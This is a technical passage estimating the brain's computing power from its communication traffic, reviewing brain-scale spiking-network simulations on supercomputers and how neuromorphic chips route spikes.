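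Christiano's own way of matching distances also implies a cluster of V100s. At one byte per synapse, the ten million neurons that he paired with a V100's memory need 10^10 to 10^11 bytes, about what the chip holds. The brain has 10,000 such groups of neurons, so a single V100 can store only about one ten-thousandth of the brain's weights, even though it can carry all of its spikes if each is counted once.

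### Counting deliveries instead of spikes

Christiano's figures for the brain count each spike once and include no synaptic weights, whereas a V100 running a neural network uses much of its memory bandwidth to fetch weights.

To compare both on the same basis, suppose that a computer has to fetch one byte of weight for every synaptic event. At one spike per second, 10^14 to 10^15 synapses require 10^14 to 10^15 bytes per second, which is 800 to 8,000 times the 1.25 × 10^11 bytes per second that the same neurons send at 10 bits per spike. Supplying this bandwidth would take 100 to 1,000 V100s, which together perform 10^16 to 10^17 FLOP/s. AI Impacts' range of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 synaptic events per second gives 18 to 640 V100s, or about 2 × 10^15 to 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

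The delivery count suits this argument better, because the ratio of 100 operations per byte compares a chip's arithmetic with its memory traffic, and a chip doing the brain's work would have to fetch the synaptic weights from memory. But using the delivery count also means assigning 100 operations to every synaptic event, when adding a weight to a neuron's voltage takes only one. A V100 cluster sized by the delivery count could therefore keep up with the brain's deliveries, but most of its arithmetic speed would be unnecessary unless synapses and dendrites do much more than add.

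### From edges to operations

A second method starts from traversed edges per second (TEPS). AI Impacts compared the graph-search and arithmetic scores of the top eight machines on the Graph500 list. Some had used only part of their hardware for the search (Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer, used 6% of its cores), so AI Impacts scaled down each machine's arithmetic speed in proportion to the share of cores it had used. The median ratio was 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 530 FLOP/s per TEPS. The mean was 1.7 billion, or about 590 FLOP/s per TEPS.

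AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* (2015) applies the median to the brain:

- low: 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS × 530 = 10^16 FLOP/s
- high: 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS × 530 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s

The eight ratios were close together, but this is limited evidence for a general law because IBM's Blue Gene/Q design dominated the top of the list, and several of the eight machines were versions of it in different sizes. AI Impacts also warns that choosing machines from the top of a graph-search ranking may bias the result slightly. Machines that are unusually good at searching graphs have fewer FLOP/s per TEPS than others. A graphics processor of the time, which was not in the sample, had about 1,000 FLOP/s per TEPS.

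This route gives an answer at least 1,000 times higher than scaling Christiano's short-distance traffic to a V100 does. Most of the gap comes from how they count spikes, since a TEPS score for the brain counts each delivery of a spike to a synapse. This can be checked with the same chip. The best single-V100 entry on Graph 500's June 2025 list scored 3.2 × 10^11 TEPS, so 56 to 2,000 V100s would match the brain's range. Assuming one byte per synaptic event gave 18 to 640 V100s. Once both routes count deliveries, they agree to within about a factor of three, even though one relies on a benchmark and the other on a data sheet.

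### Newer machines give different answers

AI Impacts used the arithmetic speed that each machine had reached on the TOP500's dense linear algebra problem, which requires 64-bit numbers. Updating the ratio requires some care because other speed figures may not be comparable. A chip's data sheet gives its peak speed, which real programs seldom reach, according to the essay series *Transformative AI and Compute*. The trade publication R&D World also warns against comparing a supercomputer's 64-bit speed with an AI chip's low-precision speed.

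Fugaku's measured 64-bit speed is 442 petaflop/s, according to TOP500 (2026). With numbers of 16 bits or fewer, it reached 2,000 petaflop/s on the HPL-AI benchmark, the trade association CompTIA reported. Fugaku's graph search used about 96% of its processors, so the table below reduces both speeds by 4%.

Estimating the 64-bit performance of the 8,192 H100s behind NVIDIA's record graph search takes more guesswork. TOP500 lists a smaller system of H200s, which have the same arithmetic units as H100s but more memory. That system reached 23.8 petaflop/s, against a theoretical peak of 26.6. Scaling these figures by the number of cores gives about 390 petaflop/s for the record cluster, with a peak of 437. The 390 is probably a little high, because larger clusters usually lose some efficiency. For 16-bit numbers, only a peak is available, about 990 teraflop/s per GPU. Hyperbolic, which rents out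 GPUs, quotes 1,979, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros.

The table applies each ratio to AI Impacts' low and high estimates for the brain. It also includes Frontier, which scored 3.0 × 10^13 TEPS on the Graph 500 list.

| Machine | Arithmetic speed used | FLOP/s per TEPS | Brain, low (FLOP/s) | Brain, high (FLOP/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
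| Eight machines in AI Impacts' sample | 64-bit, measured | 530 | 10^16 | 3 × 10^17 |
| 8,192 H100s | 64-bit, scaled from a measurement | 950 | 2 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^17 |
| 8,192 H100s | 64-bit, peak | 1,070 | 2 × 10^16 | 7 × 10^17 |
| Fugaku | 64-bit, measured | 2,100 | 4 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^18 |
| Fugaku | 16-bit or less, measured | 9,400 | 1.7 × 10^17 | 6 × 10^18 |
| 8,192 H100s | 16-bit, peak | 20,000 | 4 × 10^17 | 1.3 × 10^19 |
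| Frontier | 64-bit, measured | 46,000 | 8 × 10^17 | 3 × 10^19 |

The choice of machine and precision changes the estimate of the brain's operations by a factor of almost 90, more than the 36-fold uncertainty about the brain's traffic. Precision alone accounts for a factor of 4.5 on Fugaku and about 19 between the two peak figures for the H100s. Nobody knows which precision is right for a comparison with the brain. If a synapse stores about five bits, simulating it requires far less than 64-bit precision, which favours the rows with the higher ratios.

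Software also changes the ratio. Better search programs doubled Fugaku's graph-search score between 2020 and 2024, which halved its 64-bit ratio from 4,300 FLOP/s per TEPS to 2,100. NVIDIA's H100 cluster, Eos, scored about 12 billion TEPS per GPU on Graph 500's list, compared with 50 billion in the record run, so its 64-bit ratio is about 4,000 instead of 950. Frontier used a program derived from Fugaku's, and its very high ratio may partly reflect a poor fit between the program and the machine. Using Fugaku's 2024 ratio instead of its 2020 ratio would halve the estimate of the brain's computing power, which should not depend on improvements in graph-search software.

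The method can be tested on machines whose arithmetic speed is known. Multiplying these newer machines' graph-search scores by AI Impacts' ratio of 530 underestimates their arithmetic speed by a factor of 1.8 for the H100 cluster, 4 for Fugaku, about 28 for Aurora (which scored 6.9 × 10^13 TEPS), and 87 for Frontier. These are all digital computers made of similar materials and designed within about a decade of one another, so the error for a brain could easily be larger.

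Ratios based on memory bandwidth have changed less over time. The same brain traffic would imply about 6.6 times as many operations at Rubin's 8-bit ratio as at the V100's 16-bit ratio. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that the ratios of traditional processors would give very low estimates for the brain. He attributed these low ratios partly to convenience, since software is easier to write when a program can operate on anything in memory without regard to communication or parallel work. The brain did not evolve to be easy to program, so at least part of the reason for the low ratios does not apply to it.

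He responds to the problem of drift by arguing that current supercomputers split their energy more evenly between communication and computation than older ones did. By the budget argument, they should be closer to a good balance, so their ratios are the ones to use. This doesn't help in choosing between Frontier and a cluster of H100s, since both are recent.

### The task matters as much as the machine

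The best balance of compute and bandwidth depends on what a machine is for, as Carlsmith notes among his objections. On the sparse benchmark HPCG, TOP500 lists Fugaku at only 16 petaflop/s and the H200 system at 0.37 petaflop/s. Fugaku's result is 75 FLOP/s per TEPS instead of 2,100, which would give the brain 1.4 × 10^15 to 5 × 10^16 FLOP/s. Scaling the H200 result up to the record cluster gives 15 FLOP/s per TEPS, which would give the brain 3 × 10^14 to 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

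These lower numbers are more appropriate if the brain's work resembles a sparse problem, as a direct simulation of spikes and synapses does. But the method is meant to estimate how much computing power would match the brain's performance with any suitable program, and most of the computation in today's AI models is dense matrix multiplication. The choice between the dense and sparse speeds depends on which program could match a brain, and the communication method doesn't help determine that.

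The number of edges is uncertain in a similar way. Carlsmith mentions that the brain may have more relevant edges than synapses, or more relevant vertices than neurons. If each branch of a dendrite processes its inputs before passing on a result, as in Wu and colleagues' artificial networks, each branch might count as a vertex. Signals from the branches to the cell body would then be additional edges, which would raise both the brain's TEPS score and the inferred number of operations.

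### Evolution and engineers had different constraints

Evolution and engineers both had to economise on energy and space, and the budget argument depends on that similarity. But Carlsmith lists several constraints that apply much more strongly to evolution. A brain has to fit in a skull, run on about 20 watts, and grow and maintain itself. Its components are slow and unreliable. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or less than a gigabyte, so it can't specify 10^14 synapses individually. Evolution also had to modify existing brains, whereas engineers can start from scratch.

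These differences affect the estimate in opposite directions. If unreliable components force the brain to send the same message through many neurons, a reliable computer could match it with less communication and, by the same ratio, fewer operations. But because synapses store a weight and apply it in the same place, operations may take few resources compared with long wires, so the brain may perform more operations per byte than a chip does. The sizes of these effects are unknown, and correcting for them would require knowledge of the brain's computations, which the method is meant to avoid relying on.

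Carlsmith thinks many of evolution's constraints make it more likely that a smaller computer would be enough. Engineers can use faster, larger and more reliable parts, and far more energy. Much of what the brain does, even internally, might be easy for a machine built this way. This argument supports the conclusion that some modest number of operations is enough, but it doesn't depend on the ratio.

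Carlsmith puts little weight on either the V100 comparison or the TEPS conversion, and AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the brain's ratio is likely to be. Christiano was somewhat more positive. He told Open Philanthropy that estimates of the brain's communication are plausibly more robust than estimates of its computation, and that they give a different indication of how powerful the brain is compared with computers. This is a good reason to compare the brain's bandwidth directly with that of computers. Using a ratio to convert the result into FLOP/s removes much of that robustness, because the answer then also depends on the machine, the precision and the benchmark.

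## Supercomputer simulations of brain-scale spiking networks

A program that simulates a network of neurons has to deliver every spike to its targets on time, so a brain-scale simulation directly tests whether a computer can handle the brain's communication traffic. By 2026, two programs had simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains. One took more than a minute to compute each second of activity, and the other's developers have not published its speed.

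### The simulation cycle

Most of these simulations use very simple neurons, such as the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has no dendrites and only one voltage. Incoming spikes raise or lower this voltage, which otherwise drifts back to its resting value. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets.

The program spreads the neurons over many nodes, and each node keeps the incoming synapses of its own neurons. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, describe how NEST, a widely used open-source simulator, then repeats three phases:

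1. **Update:** each node advances the voltages of its neurons, usually in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and records which neurons fire.
2. **Exchange:** the nodes send each other the spikes from the steps they have just computed.
3. **Delivery:** each node looks up the target synapses of every spike it has received and adds their weights to the inputs of the receiving neurons.

Spikes take time to reach their targets, so each neuron has a circular table with one slot for each upcoming time step. If a neuron fires at 10 milliseconds and its signal takes 3 milliseconds to arrive, the program adds the synapse's weight to the target neuron's slot for 13 milliseconds.

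The shortest delay in the network determines how often the nodes must exchange spikes. In the network that Pronold and colleagues used, every spike takes 1.5 milliseconds to arrive, so nothing that happens on one node can affect another any sooner. Each node can therefore compute 15 steps of 0.1 milliseconds between exchanges, which makes 667 exchanges per simulated second. If the shortest delay were 0.1 milliseconds, the nodes would have to exchange spikes after every step, or 10,000 times per simulated second.

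Delays that short occur only between neurons a few micrometres apart, so a program that kept neighbouring neurons on the same node could exchange spikes between nodes less often. NEST instead assigns neurons to the nodes in turn. This spreads the work from a burst of activity in one part of the network evenly across all the nodes, but it also puts most neighbours on different nodes.

Some simulators send spikes while they compute. Feng, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *OACM*, mention MONET, which exchanges spikes twice per shortest delay, so the spikes from one half of the interval can travel while the nodes compute the other half.

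### Small and irregular messages

Few neurons fire in any given step, and the targets of each one are scattered over many nodes, so the nodes exchange a very large number of tiny messages. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of the whole human brain on the supercomputer LineShine. It ran about 295,000 processes (copies of the program working in parallel), 16 on each node. Each process sent spikes to about 19,000 others on average, with a range from 224 to nearly 92,000.

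The average message was 357 bytes long, and the largest was 53,320 bytes. Network links approach their full speed only with packets of about 4 to 8 kilobytes. If full speed requires 8-kilobyte packets, sending 357 bytes at a time uses only 4.4% of the bandwidth.

If each process sent one average-sized message to every partner at every step, each node would send 108 megabytes per step. That would take 0.54 milliseconds at the node's full bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second, and about 12 milliseconds at 4.4% of it. The paper does not give the length of a time step, but it was probably 0.1 milliseconds. The average delay of 76 steps would then be about 8 milliseconds, which is much more common in the brain than the 76 milliseconds that 1-millisecond steps would imply. To keep pace with a brain, the machine would then have to finish each step in 0.1 milliseconds.

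Supercomputer programs normally communicate through MPI, a standard message-passing library. One MPI call sends every process's data to all the others. In a brain simulation, each process then receives a huge number of spikes it doesn't need and has to search them for the few it does. Sending each process a separate message with only the spikes it needs avoids the search but requires far too many connections.

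CerebroSim arranges the processes in a virtual grid and passes spikes along it in several hops. At each hop, it combines all the spikes going the same way into larger packets. It first sends the spikes that are due immediately, then uses any spare capacity for spikes due in later steps. Sending spikes this way made the whole simulation 59% to 262% faster than using MPI's standard calls, on the same hardware and with the same simulated network.

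### CerebroSim on LineShine

CerebroSim, which its developers described in September 2026, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's 22,680 nodes. The team used MRI scans to divide the brain into about 20,000 blocks. They assigned neurons to each block in proportion to its grey matter, with 16 billion in the cortex and 70 billion elsewhere. Scans of the white matter gave the probability that a neuron in one block connects to a neuron in another, and the program drew individual synapses at random from these probabilities. The simulated neurons averaged fewer than 1,200 synapses each, near the bottom of the textbook range.

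The simulation performed 24.44 × 10^15 floating-point operations per second, or 1.1% of the combined theoretical peak of its nodes (120.6 × 10^12 each). LineShine is 90 times as fast when solving dense equations as it was in the simulation. On the sparse benchmark HPCG, it reaches 0.8% of its peak, which is close to the simulation's share.

A low share of the peak shows that the arithmetic units were mostly idle, but not why. They might have been waiting for memory, the network or other instructions, such as the integer operations that find a synapse. The paper's scaling tests are more informative. When the team increased the size of the network in proportion to the number of nodes, from 144 to 18,432, the computation time stayed between 2,867 and 2,930 seconds. The main phase of the simulation lost only 9% of its efficiency. The loss was 23% when the time needed to set up the network and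 finish the run was included.

Speeding up the simulation of a fixed-size network by adding compute nodes is harder, because each node then has less to compute while it waits for messages. The table shows the efficiency achieved, where 100% would mean that doubling the number of nodes always doubled the speed.

| Simulated network | Increase in nodes | Efficiency | Neurons per node at the end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
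| Quarter of the brain | 576 to 9,216 | 90% | 2.3 million |
| Half of the brain | 2,304 to 9,216 | 93% | 4.7 million |
| Half of the brain | 2,304 to 18,432 | 71% | 2.3 million |
| Whole brain | 4,608 to 18,432 | 94% | 4.7 million |

Feng and colleagues attribute the fall to 71% to communication that the program could no longer overlap with computation. The quarter-brain run supports this explanation. It ended with the same number of neurons per node, so each node had about as much computing to do, but half as many nodes had to exchange spikes, and the efficiency was 90%.

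For the half-brain network, doubling the number of nodes from 9,216 to 18,432 made the simulation only about 1.5 times as fast. The whole-brain run used most of LineShine and would need a larger machine to go much faster. With twice as many nodes, it would have as few neurons per node as the half-brain run on 18,432 nodes, and even more nodes exchanging spikes, so it would probably lose at least as much efficiency.

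### How fast the whole-brain simulations run

The paper does not give the duration of the simulated brain activity or the neurons' firing rate. Without those figures, readers cannot calculate CerebroSim's real-time factor (the seconds it needs to compute one second of brain activity) or how many synaptic events it processed per second.

If the run covered only one second of activity, the real-time factor was about 2,900. The number of operations suggests it covered more. At 24.44 × 10^15 operations per second, the computer could do about 800 million operations per neuron in 2,900 seconds. With 10,000 steps in one simulated second, that would be about 80,000 operations per neuron per step, while a neuron this simple needs perhaps a few dozen, plus a few more for each spike it receives. To match AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain, 1.8 × 10^13 TEPS, the run would have had to cover nearly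 nine minutes of activity at one spike per neuron per second.

The Digital Brain, an earlier simulation by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, has published speeds. It also has 86 billion neurons, but only 47.8 trillion synapses, and it ran on 14,012 GPUs. The team measured its speed at three average firing rates. The number of synapses times the firing rate, divided by the running time, gives the synaptic events it processed per second.

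| Average firing rate | Seconds to compute one second | Synaptic events processed per second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 per second | 65 | 5.1 × 10^12 |
| 15 per second | 79 | 9.1 × 10^12 |
| 30 per second | 119 | 1.2 × 10^13 |

The highest figure is two thirds of AI Impacts' low estimate for the brain and about 1/50 of the high one. Each GPU processed just under a billion events per second, while each H100 in the record graph search scored 50 billion TEPS. The machines use different GPUs, and the graph search probably skipped most of its edges, so the gap in actual work is much smaller than a factor of 50.

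Quadrupling the firing rate less than doubled the running time. A straight line through the fastest and slowest runs implies that the Digital Brain would need about 49 seconds per simulated second even if no neuron fired. That time would go to work that doesn't depend on spikes, such as updating every neuron at each time step and synchronizing the GPUs.

This is a problem for predictions based on TEPS. At Lennie's estimate of 0.16 spikes per second, the simulated network would have only 7.6 × 10^12 synaptic events per second of brain time. The machine processed more than that each second in its two faster-firing runs, so judging by throughput alone, it should be able to simulate the network in real time. But by the straight-line estimate, it would run about 49 times slower than real time. Three measurements on one system are too few to fix that number precisely, but they show that a machine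 can have enough throughput for the brain's traffic and still run much slower than the brain.

### Smaller networks and more detailed neurons

The largest detailed simulation of a cortex is much smaller. A team including the Allen Institute in Seattle used Fugaku to simulate the whole cortex of a mouse, with 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The Allen Institute says its model captures the structure of cells down to their branches. GeekWire reports that the simulation ran on 145,728 nodes and took at most 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

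These neurons require far more arithmetic than the simple ones. The CerebroSim paper cites an estimated speed of 7.31 × 10^15 operations per second for the mouse simulation. If the simulation ran at that speed for 32 seconds, it performed about 26 billion operations per neuron to simulate one second of activity. At one spike per neuron per second, that is 9 million operations for every synaptic event. Most of these operations must go into calculating voltages along the branches, so the speed of a simulation like this depends much less on how fast the machine can move spikes.

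Other groups have used simple neuron models to simulate parts of monkey brains. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model of 32 vision-related areas of macaque cortex, run on NEST GPU, a version of NEST for graphics processors. The model represents each area by a one-square-millimetre patch and has 4.1 million neurons and 24 billion synapses in total. On 32 V100 GPUs, simulating one second of activity took about 15 seconds.

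Each V100 could hold only one area, or about 760 million synapses. At that density, storing the number of synapses AI Impacts estimates for the human brain would take roughly 240,000 to 420,000 V100s. Carlsmith's comparison, which assumed one byte per synapse, gave 3,000 to 30,000. Working simulators need much more memory per synapse because they store its target and delay as well as its weight. In NEST, a synapse typically takes a few tens of bytes.

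Golosio and colleagues' largest run used 1,024 newer GPUs to simulate 230 million neurons, firing about eight times per second, and 2.6 trillion synapses. They project that their method could simulate 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, roughly the size of the human cortex, on JUPITER. Forschungszentrum Jülich's *JUPITER Remains Among the Five Fastest Supercomputers* calls JUPITER the most powerful supercomputer in Europe.

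The projection is mainly about memory. To test configurations too large to run, the team had a few GPUs build only their own shares of a much bigger network, without simulating any activity. This shows whether the network would fit in memory and how long it would take to build, but not how fast it would run. In early 2026, a group at Jülich led by Markus Diesmann was preparing to simulate a network of this size on JUPITER. It is unclear whether the full run has taken place.

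The table compares the runs whose speeds are known. It includes a model of marmoset cortex that Feng, Zeng and colleagues used to test OACM, their method for exchanging spikes.

| Simulation | Hardware | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds to compute one second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Brain, human | 14,012 GPUs | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 65 to 119 |
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 9 million | 26 billion | up to 32 |
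| NEST GPU, macaque visual areas | 32 V100s | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 15 |
| OACM, marmoset cortex | 174 nodes | 9.7 million | 37 billion | 9 |

All of these simulations run slower than a brain, including those with thousands of times fewer neurons than the human brain. At the Digital Brain's best speed, simulating one day would take more than two months, so simulating learning over days or weeks is impractical.

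### Delivery from memory or exchange between nodes

Developers disagree about what slows these programs down. Pronold and colleagues found that NEST spends most of its time on spike delivery. Golosio and colleagues write that the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons is the exchange of spikes between nodes, whether the nodes use GPUs or ordinary processors. Feng and colleagues, in their work on OACM, likewise call communication and synchronisation the most time-consuming part of multi-node simulations.

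Delivery is slow because it requires data from unpredictable places in memory. On each node, NEST stores all the synapses from one sending neuron next to each other, so a processor can read them in sequence. This works well on a small machine. As the network grows, each neuron's synapses spread over more processors, so each processor has fewer of them to read in sequence when a spike arrives.

Pronold and colleagues derive how quickly this happens. Suppose each neuron has K outgoing synapses, spread at random over T threads (streams of instructions that each handle a share of the neurons). With x = K/T, the average number of synapses that a thread finds for a spike, when it finds any at all, is

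x / (1 − e^(−x)).

In the test network, K is 11,250. On one node with 24 threads, each spike leads to about 470 consecutive synapses on each thread. With 11,250 threads, or about 470 nodes, it leads to an average of only 1.6 on each thread that has any, so almost every synapse requires a separate jump in memory. The receiving neurons are scattered in memory even on a small machine, because each one gets input from thousands of senders.

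The team measured the effect by adding nodes while keeping 125,000 neurons on each process, with two processes per node. Between 2 and 512 processes, the time spent on delivery almost quadrupled, although the number of synapses per process stayed the same. The scattering caused part of this increase. In NEST's original program, every thread also had to read all the spikes that reached its process to find the ones it needed, and the number of irrelevant spikes grew with the network.

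Sorting the spikes by thread before delivery halved the number of instructions in this phase and cut the total simulation time by up to 40%. In a companion paper, Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021) cut the time by up to 50% with techniques such as requesting data from memory before the processor needs it. These gains are good evidence that delivery was the bottleneck on the machines they tested, since speeding up a minor phase could not have saved so much time.

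In their own measurements, delivery's share of the total time also fell, to less than half above 512 processes, because exchange had become slower. Once almost every synapse on a node has a different sender, delivery can't become any more scattered, so the time it takes per node levels off, while the time for exchange continues to rise with the number of nodes.

Feng and colleagues built OACM on the CORTEX simulator and tested it under conditions where communication matters much more. When they used CORTEX to simulate 1.5 seconds of activity in their marmoset model on 174 nodes, communication and synchronisation took more than 70% of the running time. These did not dominate the running time with a smaller network on one to eight nodes.

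The number of neurons per node explains much of the difference between these results. When a program divides a fixed network among more nodes, each node has fewer neurons and synapses to process but still has to wait for spikes from all the others. The table compares the measurements.

| Simulation | Nodes | Neurons per node | Where the time goes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NEST | 1 to 256 | 250,000 | Mostly delivery |
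| NEST | more than 256 | 250,000 | Less than half on delivery, with exchange growing |
| CORTEX, marmoset cortex | 174 | 56,000 | More than 70% on exchange and waiting |
| CerebroSim, whole brain | 18,432 | 4.7 million | Mostly computation, with exchange largely hidden |
| CerebroSim, half of the brain | 18,432 | 2.3 million | Computation can no longer hide the exchange |

CerebroSim used about 100 times as many nodes as CORTEX, but it also had more than 80 times as many neurons on each, so its nodes had enough to compute while messages were in transit. The number of nodes alone therefore doesn't determine whether communication is the bottleneck. Communication becomes the bottleneck when a team adds nodes to make a given network run faster, as it would have to do to reach the speed of a brain.

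CORTEX spends much of its exchange time waiting, because its standard MPI call makes all the processes wait for the slowest one. The 70% therefore includes delays caused by uneven workloads as well as the time the data takes to travel. OACM reduces the waiting by letting each process run ahead for up to 20 steps without confirming that it has received every spike. If a spike arrives late, the program returns the affected neurons to an earlier state and recalculates them. If this changes whether a neuron fired, the program sends a correction that cancels the mistaken spike or adds the missing one.

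OACM hid almost all the communication behind computation, but it was at most 1.4 times as fast as CORTEX. Removing 70% of the running time without adding other work would have made it more than three times as fast. The recalculation and the remaining synchronisation took up most of the time saved.

The difference between OACM and NEST looks much larger. As the number of nodes rose from 58 to 174, NEST's time for the marmoset model rose from 72 to 295 seconds, while OACM's fell from 18 to 13, making OACM 22.6 times as fast on the largest configuration. But such comparisons depend heavily on how each simulator is set up. *Continuous benchmarking* (Vogelsang, Lober et al., 2026) reports that researchers who tried to reproduce NEST benchmarks with supposedly identical settings sometimes got significantly different results, and in some cases needed months to find the tiny differences responsible.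 NEST's slowdown with more nodes fits the other evidence about exchange, but the factor of 22.6 may be due as much to the settings as to the two methods.

The firing rate matters too, and most tests use a high one. Neurons in Pronold and colleagues' network fired 7.6 times per second, 47 times Lennie's estimate for the human cortex. Each neuron had 11,250 synapses and was updated every 0.1 milliseconds, so it received about eight synaptic events per update. At Lennie's rate, it would receive about one event every five or six updates. Delivery would then be much faster, and the program would spend most of its time updating neurons that receive no input and synchronising nodes that have few spikes to send. The Digital Brain's estimated time of 49 seconds without any spikes suggests the same.

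A program could avoid much of this work by updating a neuron only when a spike reaches it. Event-driven simulators do this, but they have to process spikes in the right order, so a node can't safely continue while an earlier spike might still be on its way. Feng and colleagues report that most of these simulators need special hardware or can't run across many nodes.

The dispute over delivery and exchange matters less for measuring the brain's capacity than it does for programmers, because both consist mainly of moving data and need little arithmetic. A simulation with simple neurons therefore supports the view that communication limits a computer that reproduces the brain's network spike by spike. This doesn't show that communication limits the brain itself, which has no separate memory to search and never has to stop to synchronise.

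### What the simulations leave out

The Digital Brain and CerebroSim have nearly as many neurons as the human brain, but their simulated neurons do much less than real ones. CerebroSim uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. If real dendrites process their inputs before passing them on, these simulations omit operations that could make up a large part of the brain's computation. The mouse cortex simulation includes such detail, but it does not establish how much of that detail matters.

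CerebroSim's synapses never change. Feng and colleagues left out learning because there isn't enough biological evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain. Learning would also slow spike delivery. Pronold and colleagues note that NEST updates a changing synapse when a spike reaches it, and that these calculations can take a considerable part of the delivery time. They used fixed synapses in their tests to separate this time from the time spent finding the targets.

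If synapses are fixed, CerebroSim doesn't have to store them individually. Much like Izhikevich's program, it can regenerate them from a formula whenever a neuron fires. The formula combines the neuron's number with a fixed starting value to produce the same apparently random targets, weights and delays every time. In a test on 144 nodes with less than 1% of the brain's regions, this method and a more compact index together reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original amount. The Digital Brain doesn't store individual synapses either, according to Golosio and colleagues.

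CerebroSim can generate its synapses instead of storing them only because the wiring contains so little information. A table with one connection probability for every pair of its 20,000 blocks has about 400 million entries, and that table, with some rules for the circuits inside each block, is enough to generate all 100 trillion synapses. In a brain, experience has adjusted the weights individually, and no short formula could reproduce them. A program simulating that brain would have to store all the weights and fetch them from memory as neurons fired. At 20 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses would take 2 petabytes, more than the 1.2 petabytes of fast memory on the nodes that CerebroSim used. Its run is therefore an easier test of data movement than a simulation of any particular person's brain would be.

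The team designed the simulated brain to reproduce activity at rest, in a healthy brain and in one with epilepsy, and it did not perform any task either. They show the spikes of 5,638 neurons from one area of the cortex, which fire steadily in the healthy version and more irregularly in the epileptic one. They also acknowledge an apparent mismatch between the output of spiking simulations and the signals that brain scanners measure.

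A machine that ran this network in real time would have enough bandwidth to carry a brain's worth of spikes between simple neurons. It could not see, speak or remember, because nobody knows how to set the 100 trillion weights to make it do so.

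## Neuromorphic chips designed around spike routing

Neuromorphic chips imitate networks of spiking neurons, and most store the synaptic weights beside the circuits that use them. This avoids much of the memory traffic that slows ordinary computers when they simulate a brain. Spikes still have to reach thousands of scattered targets, and designers have tried several ways to route them.

### Sharing one wire among many neurons

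A chip's wires lie in a few flat layers, so there isn't room to give every neuron its own wires to thousands of others. But a wire on a chip can carry hundreds of millions of signals per second, while a typical axon carries about one. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, point out that this speed can make up for the lack of wires by letting many neurons share each one.

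Neuromorphic chips usually send spikes from many neurons over shared wires using address-event representation. When a neuron fires, the chip sends a short packet containing the neuron's number, or address. In a system that runs in real time, the packet needs no other content, because its arrival time shows when the neuron fired. The receiving circuit looks up the address to find the synapses that the spike should reach.

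Suppose a chip has a million neurons that each fire 10 times per second. It produces 10 million packets per second, or one every 100 nanoseconds on average. A 20-bit address can distinguish a million neurons, so the addresses total 200 million bits per second. A single link can carry this traffic. In *A bi-directional Address-Event transceiver block*, Qiao and Indiveri (2019) measured a link that delivered 28.6 million 26-bit packets per second, using 11 picojoules per packet. The chip's traffic would keep that link busy 35% of the time and use about a tenth of a milliwatt.

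If each neuron has 1,000 targets, the same spikes cause 10 billion synaptic events per second. Sending a separate packet to every target would take about 350 of these links. But if each neuron's targets are on 20 other chips, its chip can send one packet to each of them, and the receiving chips can look up the individual synapses. This reduces the traffic to 200 million packets per second, which seven links could carry. The receiving chips still have to read and add 10 billion weights per second.

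Bursts are harder to handle than the average rate. If 5% of the million neurons fire within the same millisecond, they produce 50,000 packets, and Qiao and Indiveri's link takes 1.75 milliseconds to send them. Some spikes then arrive late, and the receiver cannot detect the delay.

### Mesh and multicast routing

Most designs arrange cores or chips in a grid and connect each one only to its neighbours, so a packet travels through a series of routers. In *MorphIC* (2019), an experimental chip, each packet that leaves the chip contains the number of horizontal and vertical steps to its destination. The routers send it along the row first, then along the column. This is simple, but each packet reaches only one destination. If a neuron has targets on ten chips in a row, its packets cross 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 links.

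SpiNNaker, a system designed at the University of Manchester, uses multicast routing instead. Its packets contain the sender's address but no destination. Each router looks up that address in a table of the links and cores that should receive a copy. The router copies the packet only where the routes to its targets separate, so reaching the ten chips in a row takes only ten link crossings.

The router in the newer SpiNNaker2 chip has about 16,000 table entries (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026, *The SpiNNaker2 chip*). An entry can ignore some of the 32 bits in a neuron's address, so one entry can route the spikes of a whole group of neurons with similar addresses. If each neuron needed its own entry, the table would be far too small for a large network.

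Other chips put the destinations in the packet. *An Efficient Multicast Addressing Encoding Scheme for Multi-Core Neuromorphic Processors* (2024) compares two ways to do so. Listing each core makes the packet longer. Specifying a region of the chip keeps the packet short, but every core in the region receives the spike, and those without targets must discard it. Some chips have no multicast between cores and send a packet to each destination core in turn.

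IBM's 2014 chip TrueNorth has a million neurons and sends spikes over a mesh. Each neuron can send to only one core, which can pass the spike on to as many as 256 of its neurons. A neuron can also have at most 256 inputs, a limit that Wang, Theilman and colleagues call unrealistic in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025). In return, the chip used only 63 milliwatts while detecting objects in video at 30 frames per second.

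BrainScaleS, developed in Heidelberg, imitates each neuron with its own analog circuit, in which a real voltage rises and falls. The circuits in BrainScaleS-2 run 1,000 times as fast as a brain, so a neuron that would fire 10 times per second in a brain fires 10,000 times per second on the chip. *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (Heinemann and Schemmel, 2026) describes a routing chip designed for BrainScaleS and tested in simulation. Each link can send a spike every nanosecond, which is enough for 100 million neurons firing 10 times per second in real time, but only 100,000 at BrainScaleS-2's speed.

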